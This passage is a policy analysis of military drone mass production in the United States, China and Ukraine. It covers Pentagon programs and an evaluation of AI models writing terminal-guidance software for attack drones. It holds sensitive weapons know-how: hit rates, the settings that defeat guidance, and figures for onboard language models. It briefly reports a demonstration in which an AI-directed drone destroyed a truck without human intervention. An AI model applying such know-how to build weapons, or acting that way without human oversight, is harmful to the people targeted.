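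This gives the United States less leverage than China has. Every electric drone needs motors and a battery, but an FPV drone can fly without a Jetson, and simple terminal guidance runs on much cheaper computers. Some Russian drones use the Orange Pi, a Chinese alternative to the Raspberry Pi, for autonomous flight. Sanctions also haven't stopped Russia from getting Jetsons. American leverage would grow if armies came to rely on drones that need more powerful chips and Washington could stop the smuggling.

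### From civilian factories to a drone army

Urbanski cites an estimate that China could build a billion armed drones a year. Feldmann and Keselman, an entrepreneur and an MIT lecturer, made the estimate in July 2025 and wrote that civilian manufacturers could retool in less than a year. They were arguing for a $25–30 billion American drone purchase, which a frightening Chinese figure helps to justify. Other publications have since repeated the number, usually without the calculation.

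They calculate that a billion drones would take less than 5% of China's battery output and less than 1% of its assembly capacity. They don't show the Chinese data behind these percentages, but their American figures allow a partial check. A billion drones would need 0.25 terawatt-hours of batteries, or 250 watt-hours each. If that is less than 5% of Chinese output, China must make more than 5 terawatt-hours a year, over six times the capacity they expect the United States to have. If China made only half that much, the drones would take 10% of its batteries, which would still be possible.

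The assembly estimate contains a mistake. It compares drones of about ten parts each with the 300 billion parts that go into American cars each year. The estimate puts the parts in a billion drones at about 1% of that total, but they would have 10 billion parts, which is 3.3%. The correction changes little, since 3.3% is also small. However, counting parts is a crude way to compare factories, because it treats fitting a bolt and soldering a motor wire as the same amount of work.

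The calculation leaves out warheads, fuzes and jam-resistant radios. A billion drones would also need 20,000 to 60,000 tonnes of magnets, ten to thirty times what Europe expected to make in 2025. China is far better placed than anyone else to supply them, but it would have to divert them from cars, turbines and other weapons.

Drones also need pilots unless they can fly themselves. At Ukraine's 2025 ratio of new pilots to new FPV drones, a billion piloted drones would require almost 17 million new pilots.

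Azhnyuk gave the even higher figure of 4 billion FPV drones, but his scenario for an attack on Taiwan or California uses a different weapon, a battery-powered fixed-wing drone that could fly 200 to 300 km from a ship. Such drones would cost more than FPVs, and China would need ships to carry them within range. The number of FPV drones China could build is therefore a poor measure of how many weapons it could use in an island war.

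Procurement records give a better idea of what the Chinese military wants. Georgetown University researchers examined thousands of its public requests for bids from three years, according to QOSHE's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a copy of their article in Foreign Affairs. They found that the military was asking for large quantities of small, cheap drones and developing swarms that could find targets and coordinate attacks. The article gives no totals, and a request for bids doesn't prove that anyone delivered the drones or that they worked.

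Tollast mentions a reported Chinese order for a million drones by 2026, the only large one for which a number is given. That would be a quarter of Ukraine's 2025 output, a thousandth of China's supposed capacity, and about five times as many drones as the Pentagon's current program will have ordered by February 2027. If the report is correct, China was preparing on a large scale but had not begun to convert its civilian industry to weapons production.

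Chinese companies are looking for military customers. *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) reports that one small firm advertises an AI module for "visual strike" that fits a 10-inch FPV drone, and that the state-owned company CETC says one person can control its swarm of 96 drones. These are sellers' claims, and nobody has published a test of either product under jamming. The evidence is firmer for larger aircraft. Defense One (2025) reports that observers have repeatedly spotted the TB-001, an attack drone from a nominally private company, near Japanese airspace, so it is probably in service.

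China's military has little recent combat experience, which the Georgetown researchers think will limit its use of AI as well as its tactics. It lacks data from real battles to train its systems, and it hasn't had to train drone crews quickly or stop them from shooting down their own side's aircraft. Azhnyuk qualifies his own warning by saying that nobody has seen Chinese drones or forces in action, and he declines to call China the world's strongest conventional power. He also notes that Russia had the larger industry in 2022 and still failed to defeat Ukraine.

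Chinese manufacturers have learned more from the war in Ukraine than the Chinese army has. Some receive Russian and Ukrainian customers on the same day, timed so that they don't meet, and those customers know which parts fail at the front. This should give China better components and a faster start in wartime production. Its officers would still have to learn how to use the drones, and FPV drones became common in Ukraine only after more than a year of full-scale war.

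## Whether the United States can buy mass late

A rich country may not need to build cheap drones in quantity until a war is close. Drone designs go out of date within months, so a country that buys late avoids stockpiling obsolete models and can copy designs that have worked elsewhere. The United States has the world's largest defense budget and its leading AI laboratories. If it can acquire drones in large numbers whenever it decides to, its low drone output in 2025 is a poor indicator of its military power. The Pentagon has been trying to acquire them in large numbers since 2023, and its programs are the best available test of whether it can.

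The United States has bought in bulk at short notice before. During the Iraq war, Defense Secretary Robert Gates pushed through a crash program that supplied tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles, although by his own account no other senior official supported it. Congress's auditors credited its success to proven technology, minimal requirements and the decision to build and test at the same time. But Hicks and Sherman recall in *Move Fast and Scale*, their insider history of the later Replicator program, that the vehicles were a finished product, troops were dying without them, and money was almost unlimited. Replicator began in peacetime, with little money and weapons that were often unfinished.

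### Replicator's plan

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023 to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, in the air and at sea, by August 2025. The Pentagon wanted them for a possible war with China. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Indo-Pacific, has spoken of using drones to turn the Taiwan Strait into a "hellscape" for an invading force, according to The Washington Times (2025). Aaron Sherman, Hicks's co-author, was her speechwriter. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, helped judge whether enough suitable weapons were close to ready.

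Hicks's team expected to spend about $500 million a year on Replicator for two years. She later put the cost at about 0.5% of the defense budget, but $500 million is only about 0.06% of a budget of more than $800 billion. The program bought Switchblades, among other weapons, and at roughly $100,000 each, $1 billion would pay for at most 10,000 of them, with nothing left for software or tests. Replicator is therefore weak evidence of what the United States could build if it made drones a priority.

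Replicator tried to save time mainly on approvals. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and one of the armed services each confirm in turn that a weapon meets a need, and choosing what to buy can take one to two years. Replicator had them decide together on a secure call. The services nominated weapons, and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, coordinated the work. A committee under Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs first met in late September 2023, and Hicks approved the first group of weapons before Christmas. Troops received the first of them in the spring of 2024. By November, the Pentagon had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to over 30.

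### Hundreds delivered

The Pentagon keeps Replicator's exact target and total secret, and some executives whose companies had contracts under the program say nobody told them the target. The most specific public evidence comes from T. S. Allen, who directed the program's first phase at the Defense Innovation Unit until the early summer of 2025. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* reports that he said his team had helped supply "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and that thousands more were on contract. The Congressional Research Service also relied on one former official, possibly Allen, for its statement that only hundreds had arrived. But The Washington Times interviewed a dozen people, including officials and executives who had worked on the program, and reached the same conclusion.

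If "multiple thousands" meant at least 2,000, Replicator would have needed to more than double its deliveries in the last two months to meet the deadline. Hicks and Sherman maintain that the program was on track when they left office in January 2025. They don't know whether it met the goal on time, but think it may have met it since.

People who worked on Replicator disagree about what went wrong. Some told The Washington Times that the Defense Innovation Unit favored newcomers whose products were still prototypes and couldn't be delivered quickly. The Defense One commentary *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* describes many of the systems as unfinished or purely conceptual. It adds that the drones had persistent technical problems, connected poorly with existing command systems, and were too expensive and slow to build in the numbers needed.

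The same commentary faults Replicator for failing to buy software that could direct large swarms of different types of drones. Hicks and Sherman report that the program's second group of purchases, which Hicks approved in the summer of 2024, emphasized this kind of software, along with communications that could survive jamming. Both accounts could be true if the Pentagon ordered the software but didn't get a working product in time, which would fit Ukraine's slow progress with swarms.

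Funding was also late. Replicator had no budget line, so officials had to find money in existing programs and ask Congress for permission to move it. Congress passed the 2024 defense budget six months late. For 2025 it passed none and kept the Pentagon on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely freezes spending in the previous year's pattern. These problems hampered a program with a two-year deadline, but they can't explain why some of the chosen drones were unfinished. Drones with the same faults would have been late even with better funding.

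The change of administration may also have delayed Replicator. One former official said the incoming Trump team treated it as "an extremely low priority" because it was Biden's. Another said the armed services bought fewer drones during the transition, so the Defense Innovation Unit had to buy some itself to compensate. Several of the services already disliked the unit, and one industry source described Replicator as caught between departments. These complaints are anonymous and come from people with reputations to protect, but they point to a weakness in any plan to buy late, because a purchase that spans an election depends on the support of both administrations.

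### Whether Replicator changed procurement

Replicator's defenders argue that its main purpose was to teach the Pentagon to buy faster, and that the number of drones mattered less. Their best evidence is that the program shortened the approval process from a year or more to about three months. Later events also support their argument. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth abolished the Pentagon's old system for approving weapons requirements and promised that "speed and volume will rule". Congress had already passed a law that July that put large sums into cheap weapons. Horowitz and other experts at the Council on Foreign Relations counted at least $7.7 billion in it for precise mass, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that $4–8 billion of the law's funding expanded the kinds of weapons Replicator had chosen.

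Horowitz, Hicks and Sherman all helped to create Replicator, so they are assessing their own work. The war in Ukraine also gave Washington a strong reason to spend more on drones, even without a pilot program. And the new administration seems to have sidelined the committee through which Hicks had run Replicator, which would be odd if it had proved its worth. The program probably sped up approvals and gave dozens of companies their first experience of military orders, but it is much harder to credit Replicator with the surge in spending. Hicks and Sherman themselves think it is too soon to call the program a turning point.

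Its results also show that approvals were only one of the delays. Officials saved about a year on paperwork, but the program still had to wait for companies to finish their designs and set up production. A late buyer can order faster decisions within its own government, but it must still wait for new factories to be built.

### The $54.6 billion request

In 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator's attack drones to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, under Special Operations Command. The group's director told senators that its operators and engineers work side by side so they can fix problems as they find them (*Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, 2026). The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026, and the administration asked for $54.6 billion for 2027, 242 times as much.

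At the $5,800 per drone that the US Army budgeted for FPV sets in 2026, the Pentagon's $54.6 billion request would pay for about 9.4 million drones, roughly what Ukraine will build in a year. American companies couldn't come close to filling such an order, and the Pentagon wasn't planning to place one. It asked for research and development money. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps set the Pentagon's spending priorities, said that with such funds "you just typically don't buy a large lot" of any one item, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*. Much of the money would have gone into developing weapons and the software to control them, so the request was a poor measure of future drone numbers.

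Only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said this money would suit fast-changing technology because the Pentagon would have more freedom over when to spend it. Defense One's commentary says the Pentagon would have up to five years, and that the group doesn't have enough contracting officers, lawyers and managers to commit that much in one year. But Breaking Defense warned from the start that another reconciliation bill was unlikely, with midterm elections approaching.

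### What Congress did with it

Senators from the president's party objected to the method. In June, *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators doubted there would be a second defense reconciliation bill. In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee published a draft budget that moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time requests into regular spending. The committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's work, spread across the armed services, and $2 billion for the counter-drone task force.

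| Stage | Amount for the group | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 budget | $225.9 million | Received |
| 2027 request, regular budget | $1 billion | Requested |
| 2027 request, reconciliation | $53.6 billion | No bill in sight |
| Senate committee's draft for 2027 | $3 billion extra | Draft |

If the draft became law and the $3 billion were added to the $1 billion in the regular request, the group's projects would get about 7% of what the administration wanted, but still almost 18 times their 2026 funding.

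The committee was far more generous to established missiles. It provided $40.6 billion for long-term contracts for nine types, including the Patriot PAC-3 and the Tomahawk, or about 93% of the $43.4 billion the administration had requested. This isn't necessarily a mistake, given the shortage of Patriots, and the draft also includes $1.9 billion for newer weapons, some of them low-cost cruise missiles. But when senators had to choose what to pay for every year, they mostly chose established weapons.

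The committee explained its objection in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the defense money in it. Continuing resolutions don't extend reconciliation funding, so a program that relies on it can run out of money while others continue. Companies also won't invest in new production lines on the basis of a single payment.

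Hurst and the senators both have a point. An army that may want a different drone in six months shouldn't have to specify it two years ahead, but a company deciding whether to build a motor plant needs to expect years of orders. A sensible budget would guarantee a yearly volume and leave the choice of model open until late.

The text of the annual defense policy bill that appeared on 8 December leaves out all $350 billion that the White House wanted through reconciliation, according to Carter (2026), in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*. The policy bill authorizes programs but doesn't fund them, so a separate reconciliation bill remained possible in theory. The contents page of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists several smaller measures on drones. One would create corridors where forces can test small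 drones and train with them, and another would set a framework for making different models work together. These would help with testing and integration, two of the eight barriers that Steckler found in the American armed forces, and would cost very little by comparison.

### Two trials for small drones

The Drone Dominance Program, run by the Defense Innovation Unit, is closer to what Ukraine does. It buys small, one-way attack drones in bulk after trials, called Gauntlets, in which military operators fly the competing models. The aim is to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027.

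| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| When and where | Early 2026, Fort Benning, Georgia | Late summer 2026, Fort Carson, Colorado |
| Drones to be bought | About 30,000 | About 60,000 |
| Range result | 24% of drones reached 10 km | All 11 models tested at long range reached 15 km |

A Ukrainian design won the first trial. This supports the case for buying late, because the United States benefited from a design Ukraine had developed in wartime. It also shows that American companies, despite their advantages in software and capital, had not produced a better cheap attack drone by early 2026.

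The second trial involved 1,858 flights by 23 models from 19 companies, as Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*. Officials described the new drones as cheaper, more capable and more dependent on American suppliers than the first batch, though parts made outside China were still in short supply. The improvement in range is large, but the two results aren't quite comparable. The first is the share of drones that reached 10 km, while the second covers only the models that the testers chose to evaluate at long distance, and a model may have "made it" to 15 km without doing so on every flight. Companies also had half a year to prepare for a test they now understood. Even so, such a clear gain in six months suggests that competition followed by orders works much better than asking for promising prototypes. American drones still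 fall short of Ukrainian FPVs, which often hit targets 30 to 40 km away.

The program's purchase of 200,000 drones is large by American standards but small by Ukrainian ones. At about 500,000 small FPV drones a month, Ukraine would build that many in 12 days. OSW estimates that a Ukrainian brigade needs 2,500 a month. If an American brigade in a similar war needed the same number, the whole purchase would supply 20 brigades for four months.

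Orders doubled between the first trial and the second. If they kept doubling every six months, the Pentagon would be buying about 3.8 million drones per half-year by the autumn of 2029, close to Ukraine's rate in 2026. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, and the program plans only two more full rounds, plus a smaller one for drones that drop bombs. Still, the calculation is consistent with the view of Travis Metz, who runs the program, that American industry is years away from matching Ukraine. At that rate of growth, three years' warning of a war would be enough time to catch up, but countries rarely get that much warning.

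### LUCAS and the cost of labor

The Pentagon has moved faster with a larger weapon, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System (LUCAS). This long-range one-way attack drone was used in combat less than a year after its contract was awarded. On 3 December 2025 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, announced that it had deployed the country's first squadron of one-way attack drones. One LUCAS has also taken off from a warship, the USS Santa Barbara.

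LUCAS avoided several of Replicator's difficulties. It had a customer in the Middle East with an immediate use for it, and it didn't depend on unfinished swarm software. The Pentagon sent a workable weapon first and is now adding better autonomy. According to Defense One, the Pentagon has chosen the American company Shield AI to install its Hivemind software, which acts as an AI pilot. A lead in AI could help a late buyer most at this stage, since a software update can improve drones already in service.

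But a country can get a new weapon into combat quickly without having it in large numbers. A squadron can start fighting with a few dozen drones from a small workshop, but replacing heavy losses every month takes production lines, suppliers and trained workers. The LUCAS program has not yet had to replace losses at that rate.

American wages, which Steckler puts at about ten times Ukrainian ones, make the test harder. If wages account for $100 of a $500 Ukrainian drone, the same hours of American work would cost $1,000 and raise the price to $1,400, before any extra cost for non-Chinese parts. A company could avoid much of that increase by automating assembly, but only if it expected enough orders to pay for the machines, and that depends on steady funding.

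High American wages matter less because the United States has a far larger defense budget. The Senate committee's draft comes to $1.07 trillion, about nine times the $120 billion that Ukraine said its 2026 defense strategy would cost. If each country spent the same share of its budget on drones, the larger American budget would roughly offset a tenfold difference in price. The United States doesn't spend the same share, because it also pays for submarines, nuclear weapons and bases around the world. Its low drone output is therefore partly a choice, though reversing it would take years.

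### 25,000 systems for Central Command

The Pentagon says it delivered 25,000 systems to Central Command in 2026, but the count is misleading because it includes counter-drone systems as well as autonomous ones. A reader could easily conclude that the United States had sent 25,000 drones to the Middle East. The press release, reprinted in Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), puts the cost at about $782 million, calls the deliveries a "massive surge" and describes the systems as cheap alternatives to weapons costing millions.

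But more than 24,000 of the systems, or about 94%, were counter-drone equipment, which can include jammers and sensors as well as interceptors. At about 300 long-range drones a day, Ukraine would need less than five days to build the 1,300 or so attack drones that Central Command received in ten months. Russia launched that many at Ukraine every five days in April. The systems cost about $31,000 each on average, but that figure probably doesn't reflect the price of the hundred or so unmanned vessels or of most of the counter-drone equipment.

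Counting only the attack drones would also mislead, because Central Command may have most needed cheap defenses against drones after the war with Iran. The delivery also suggests that the United States can field some systems in large numbers within a year. The task force that supplied the counter-drone systems had taken over the less famous second phase of Replicator, which Hicks's successors kept going. On this evidence, the second phase has produced larger numbers than the first, although the release doesn't show how many of the 24,000 systems came from it.

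### A new command by October 2027

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. It is due to open by 1 October 2027 under a four-star commander, once Congress passes the necessary legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already put a similar command in its version of the defense policy bill in June, according to *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026).

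Until then, an interim team called Project Agincourt is working out how the command should operate. Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the team. They are to connect combat units directly with engineers and companies and give those units more say over what to buy. Hegseth also announced new job categories so that soldiers can make a career of operating autonomous weapons. "Ukraine's lesson is not that one type of drone wins wars," he said, but that armed forces need a system built to adapt (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon's leadership thus agrees with the scholars who put organization ahead of equipment.

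Marks had told senators in March that the decisive advantage lies in how a force organizes its drones. His example was Rubicon, a Russian unit that buys its own equipment, trains its own crews and hunts artillery and supplies behind Ukrainian lines. But one specialized unit is easier to build than a command that must serve the whole American military, and Rubicon learned its methods by fighting every day.

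The command would reverse Hicks's choice to leave purchases to the armed services. She made that choice partly because Senate appropriators insisted on it and partly because she thought a central office would change little in the long run. Gates had set up a central task force to get surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan. In her and Sherman's account, such efforts brought quick results but few lasting changes in how the services bought weapons. Replicator's experience supports central buying, since the services were slow to buy and quarreled with the office that coordinated them. A central command seems the better choice if a war is likely within a few years. Over a longer period, much depends on whether officers in the Army, Navy and Air Force come to see drones as their responsibility. The Senate committee evidently worries about this, since it deliberately spread its drone money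 across the services.

The rules for using such weapons are also unsettled. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels" of human judgment over the use of force, and Defense One's commentary argues that nobody could supervise thousands of drones at once. The policy's wording doesn't require a person to approve every strike, so commanders have some discretion. But they will need to decide what a crew must check before releasing a swarm, and crews will then have to practice those checks.

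Pilot training would not limit a force of the size now planned. At Ukraine's 2025 ratio of about one new pilot for every 60 FPV drones, 200,000 drones would require some 3,300 pilots, whom the American armed forces could train within a few months. Ten million drones would require nearly 170,000 pilots, about the size of the active-duty Marine Corps.

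## Whether factories and frontier models are substitutes or complements

The Pentagon's plan to put an AI pilot on LUCAS drones already in service would use better software to get more out of a small fleet. Anyone who ranks states by drones alone, or by models alone, makes the stronger assumption that plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. Economists call two goods substitutes if having more of one makes the other less useful, as with gas and electric stoves, and complements if it makes the other more useful, as with cars and roads.

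Factories and frontier models look like complements in a drone attack. Software that raised the hit rate from 43% to 62% would give 190 extra hits to a force launching 1,000 drones and 190,000 to a force launching a million. Good software can also replace some drones, but only until every drone hits its target. Ukraine built about forty times as many drones as the United States in 2025. If both had started with a 20% hit rate and better software had then raised the American rate to 100%, Ukraine could still have scored eight times as many hits.

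### Frontier models as drone engineers

This arithmetic matters for ranking states only if better frontier models lead to better drone software. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested this by having models write flight software for a simulated quadcopter. The main test simulated terminal guidance. Each flight began in the air, 300 to 450 meters from a vehicle on a road, and the software had 90 seconds to fly the drone into the vehicle, which was marked only in the first camera image.

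After each launch, each model received the results and could revise its software. Each model made five attempts in each of nine settings, with 12 launches per attempt, for a total of 540 launches. The settings differed in how the vehicle moved, how clearly it stood out and what was around it. Four of the models were Anthropic's own, and the fifth, Kimi K3, is an open-weight Chinese model.

| Model | Parked, brightly colored car | Car at road speed | All nine settings |
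|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

When the car was a dull color, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8% of launches. Camouflage, evasive driving and parked decoys defeated nearly every attempt by every model.

The 20% is an average over settings that Anthropic chose, and easier settings would have raised it, so it isn't a forecast of how often such drones would hit in combat. It also includes launches made while the model was still correcting its mistakes, whereas an army would install only the finished version. Small differences between models may be luck, since each model made only five separate attempts per setting. But Opus 5 scored about 108 hits and Kimi K3 scored nine, a gap far too large to be chance.

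A general ranking of models would not have predicted these results. Opus 5 came first in the drone test, but when the same study had models work out where photographs were taken, it was typically off by 181 km, compared with 37 and 47 km for the two Mythos models.

The gap between the American and Chinese models also varied with the task. When the drone had to drop a weight on a stationary target, Kimi K3 came within five meters on 83% of flights, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5 did so on almost all of them. When the target moved slowly, Kimi K3 came that close on 53% of flights and Opus 5 on 76%. In a third test, the drone had to reach a destination despite interference with its satellite navigation. Kimi K3 flew well without interference but ended more than 100 meters off under every kind of it. Opus 5 got within five meters on about a third of flights when the signal disappeared, but no model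 handled a slowly drifting false signal well. The American lead was therefore largest in conditions like those in Ukraine, where jamming is constant, though even the best models often failed in them.

The simulated scenery was much simpler than a real landscape, which made the task easier. But real drones can carry better cameras, and some have a separate module that tracks the target, which would have prevented the most common failure in the harder settings. The models also worked without the internet or human help. Anthropic therefore considers the scores a lower bound, though it acknowledges that nothing replaces testing on hardware. It also didn't measure how much the models would help engineers who already know the work.

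Ukraine has no frontier laboratory, but its engineers know how to build drone guidance. In combat, drones with The Fourth Law's guidance module hit their targets on almost 72% of one unit's launches. This shows that a country can build good guidance without leading in general AI. For such a country, a frontier model would mainly save engineers' time. Anthropic expects frontier models to make a bigger difference to groups that never had such engineers, but says those groups would probably still lack materials and factories.

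A country's lead in AI models helps its drones only if the companies that make the models allow that use. Anthropic now tries to block requests for weapons development, after finding that customers had misused its models for this purpose. Its relations with the Pentagon had already broken down because it wanted limits on the use of its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use" (Scharre, *Losing the War of the Future*, Foreign Affairs, 2026). More than 600 Google employees also urged their company to refuse all classified work with its models. A government can use a downloaded open-weight model without anyone's permission, so a slightly worse model can be more useful to an army than a better one whose use is restricted.

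### Language models on board

Frontier models could also matter more if drones carried language models. *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"*, an essay from the Carnegie AI Safety newsletter, argues that this would return the advantage to the superpowers. Cheap drones with simple guidance have let weaker forces hurt stronger ones. The essay predicts that the next step will be a language model that directs a drone's vision, navigation and flight software and can plan a whole mission. One person could then command a swarm in ordinary language.

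The essay accepts that small countries could afford such models, but argues that a model's decisions are only as good as the information it receives, and that the United States and China collect far more information through satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies. Maven alone had 179 live data feeds in 2024. If those systems could send a target straight to drones already circling nearby, an attack that now takes hours might take minutes.

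Whether a small drone can run a useful language model depends partly on weight and power. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026), a survey of research on drones that follow spoken or written instructions, found in April that current models needed more computing hardware than light drones could carry. The few that ran on board responded too slowly for practical flight. In October, *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) reported that a model with 11 billion parameters took about 3.5 seconds per decision on a powerful graphics card. A drone flying at 20 meters per second covers 70 meters in that time. On a weaker card, the simulated drone left its safety zone.

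Researchers get around this by using smaller models and running them less often. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026) describes a drone that runs a half-billion-parameter language model on a computer that weighs about 180 grams with its mounting board and draws up to 25 watts. The drone runs the model once for each new kind of object and stores the answer, while other software checks the surroundings about ten times a second.

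By November the limits had eased further. *A Hierarchical Onboard Vision-Language-Navigation Framework for Aerial Robots in Complex Environments* (2026) reports running models with 2 to 7 billion parameters entirely on the same type of onboard computer. Better software cut the time a 4-billion-parameter model needs for each token, a word or piece of a word, from 0.508 to 0.062 seconds. A 30-token answer would take just under two seconds, or about 37 meters of flight at 20 meters per second. That is too slow for the last moments of an attack but fast enough for choosing a route or an area to search, which is the job the newsletter essay discusses. The models still could not reliably pick out the fifth tree in a row, and they failed to recognize a spoon in a kitchen because it was too small.

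These were civilian experiments without jamming or camouflage. The closest military example is a demonstration by the American company Scout AI, in which language-model agents directed a ground vehicle and two drones. According to TechSpot, one of the drones blew up an unarmed truck without human intervention during the attack. A company demonstration against an undefended truck shows that the agents and vehicles can work together, but not how often they would do so in combat.

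A drone could instead use a large model on a distant server. *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) compares this with running everything on board and with splitting the work, where the drone processes each image and sends a compact version to the server, which writes the answer. Both server options need a working data link. The superpowers' advantage in information also depends on one, because a drone that has lost contact won't learn about a tank that a satellite has found. The newsletter essay suggests narrow optical links, which are harder to jam than radio, but a cheap drone would have to carry the equipment and keep it aimed.

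Operators can load some information onto a drone before launch. Ukraine's long-range drones already navigate with stored satellite images, and a superpower could supply newer and better images. These would help most against buildings and other fixed targets, because a stored image of a moving convoy is soon out of date.

Models will probably spread beyond a few countries. The researchers who built the half-billion-parameter system tried models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Phi families, which anyone can download. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that rivals now reproduce AI breakthroughs within months or even weeks, so the advantage moves to whoever has the computing power and skilled people to use them fastest. The superpowers also don't lead in every kind of data. Ukraine has recorded centuries' worth of combat footage, while China has little data from real battles.

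The essay's argument is strongest for a superpower using drones large enough to carry a better computer against an opponent that can't jam their links. It is much weaker on a heavily jammed front, where a $70 guidance module already handles the most urgent task.

### Factories that build factories

Advanced AI could also change how many drones a country can make. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from the research group Forethought, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a three-stage "industrial explosion" in which AI first directs human workers, then robots build more robots and factories without human workers, and finally machines assemble products atom by atom. They consider whether authoritarian states could win the race to industrial dominance even if they lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the work people do.

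In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. He uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and how much equipment each one holds. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work and that nobody invents anything else, so growth depends on how quickly machines can make more machines.

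A simplified economy with one product shows the method. Suppose it needs $1 of equipment to produce $1 of output a year, and that materials and repairs use up 44 cents of each dollar produced. If the other 56 cents all go into new equipment, the economy grows at a rate of 0.56 a year:

doubling time = ln 2 / 0.56 ≈ 1.2 years

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, the technical version of Binder's argument, gives the same rate in its full calculation for today's American production methods. Allowing for construction delays and costlier raw materials lowers the rate to 0.45, a doubling time of about a year and a half. People would also consume some of the output, which would slow growth further.

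If production doubles every year, a country two years ahead would produce four times as much as its rival, and Binder expects it to outproduce the rival in every weapon "from artillery shells to drones". Most estimates put American models four to nine months ahead of Chinese ones, and a lead of that length would mean only 26 to 68% more production.

These figures are for two countries that start with equal industries, but China starts far ahead. In 2022 it made $27.1 billion of machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts, compared with $5.9 billion for the United States, according to ITIF's *Mapping Industrial Strength* (2025). That is 4.6 times as much, so an American industry doubling every year would need about 2.2 years to catch up, even if China's didn't grow. The gap is similar for manufacturing as a whole. ChinaTalk's *Manufacturing’s Missing Revolution* cites a United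 Nations projection that in 2030 the United States will have 11% of world manufacturing and China perhaps 45%, a gap of two doublings, or two years at the same rate. Two years is the top of the range that Anthropic hopes American policy could achieve.

The real lead would have to be even longer, because growth would start slowly. Machinery is 1.1% of American output now but would be about 17% in the fastest-growing economy. Binder expects the first doubling of total production to take several years, partly because the machine tools needed to build robots would be scarce. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, and owners would bring idle factories back into use. AI would make existing factories more valuable in those first years, though it would eventually make new ones easier to build.

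Political systems could matter too, because a government that can hold down consumption can reinvest more. In one of Binder's examples, two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year if they reinvested everything. If one does so and the other reinvests half, the first has about twice the production after two years. This is one way an authoritarian state with slightly worse AI could end up with more weapons. It would need AI good enough to run the factories, though, so a rival's lead in AI could still determine who starts growing first.

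Davidson and MacAskill also discuss whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year technological lead. An economy growing at 2.3% a year takes 30 years to double, and in the past its technology improved during that time. But Binder's economy doubles by building more of the same machines, so a country that doubled its drone stock this way would not have better drones.

Jones and Tonetti doubt that growth will be anything like this fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat production as a chain of tasks in which the scarcest holds back the rest. They describe output Y as a combination of the amounts Yᵢ of each task:

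Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can make up for another. When σ is below one, total output can never exceed that of the scarcest task, even if machines do all the others infinitely fast. In one simulation, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060.

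Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers released from the other nineteen could all move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers. The argument is stronger for tasks that most people can learn quickly than for a shortage of refined neodymium, because a new plant takes years to build however many workers are available.

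Much of this disagreement is about whether full automation will happen, not about what would follow. Binder assumes it will happen, while Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that the need to automate nearly every weak link delays the large gains. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces the divide to how seriously each side takes these bottlenecks. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. The objection is fair, and there is even less evidence about weapons. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* points out that almost nobody has estimated how long capable AI would take to develop particular physical technologies.

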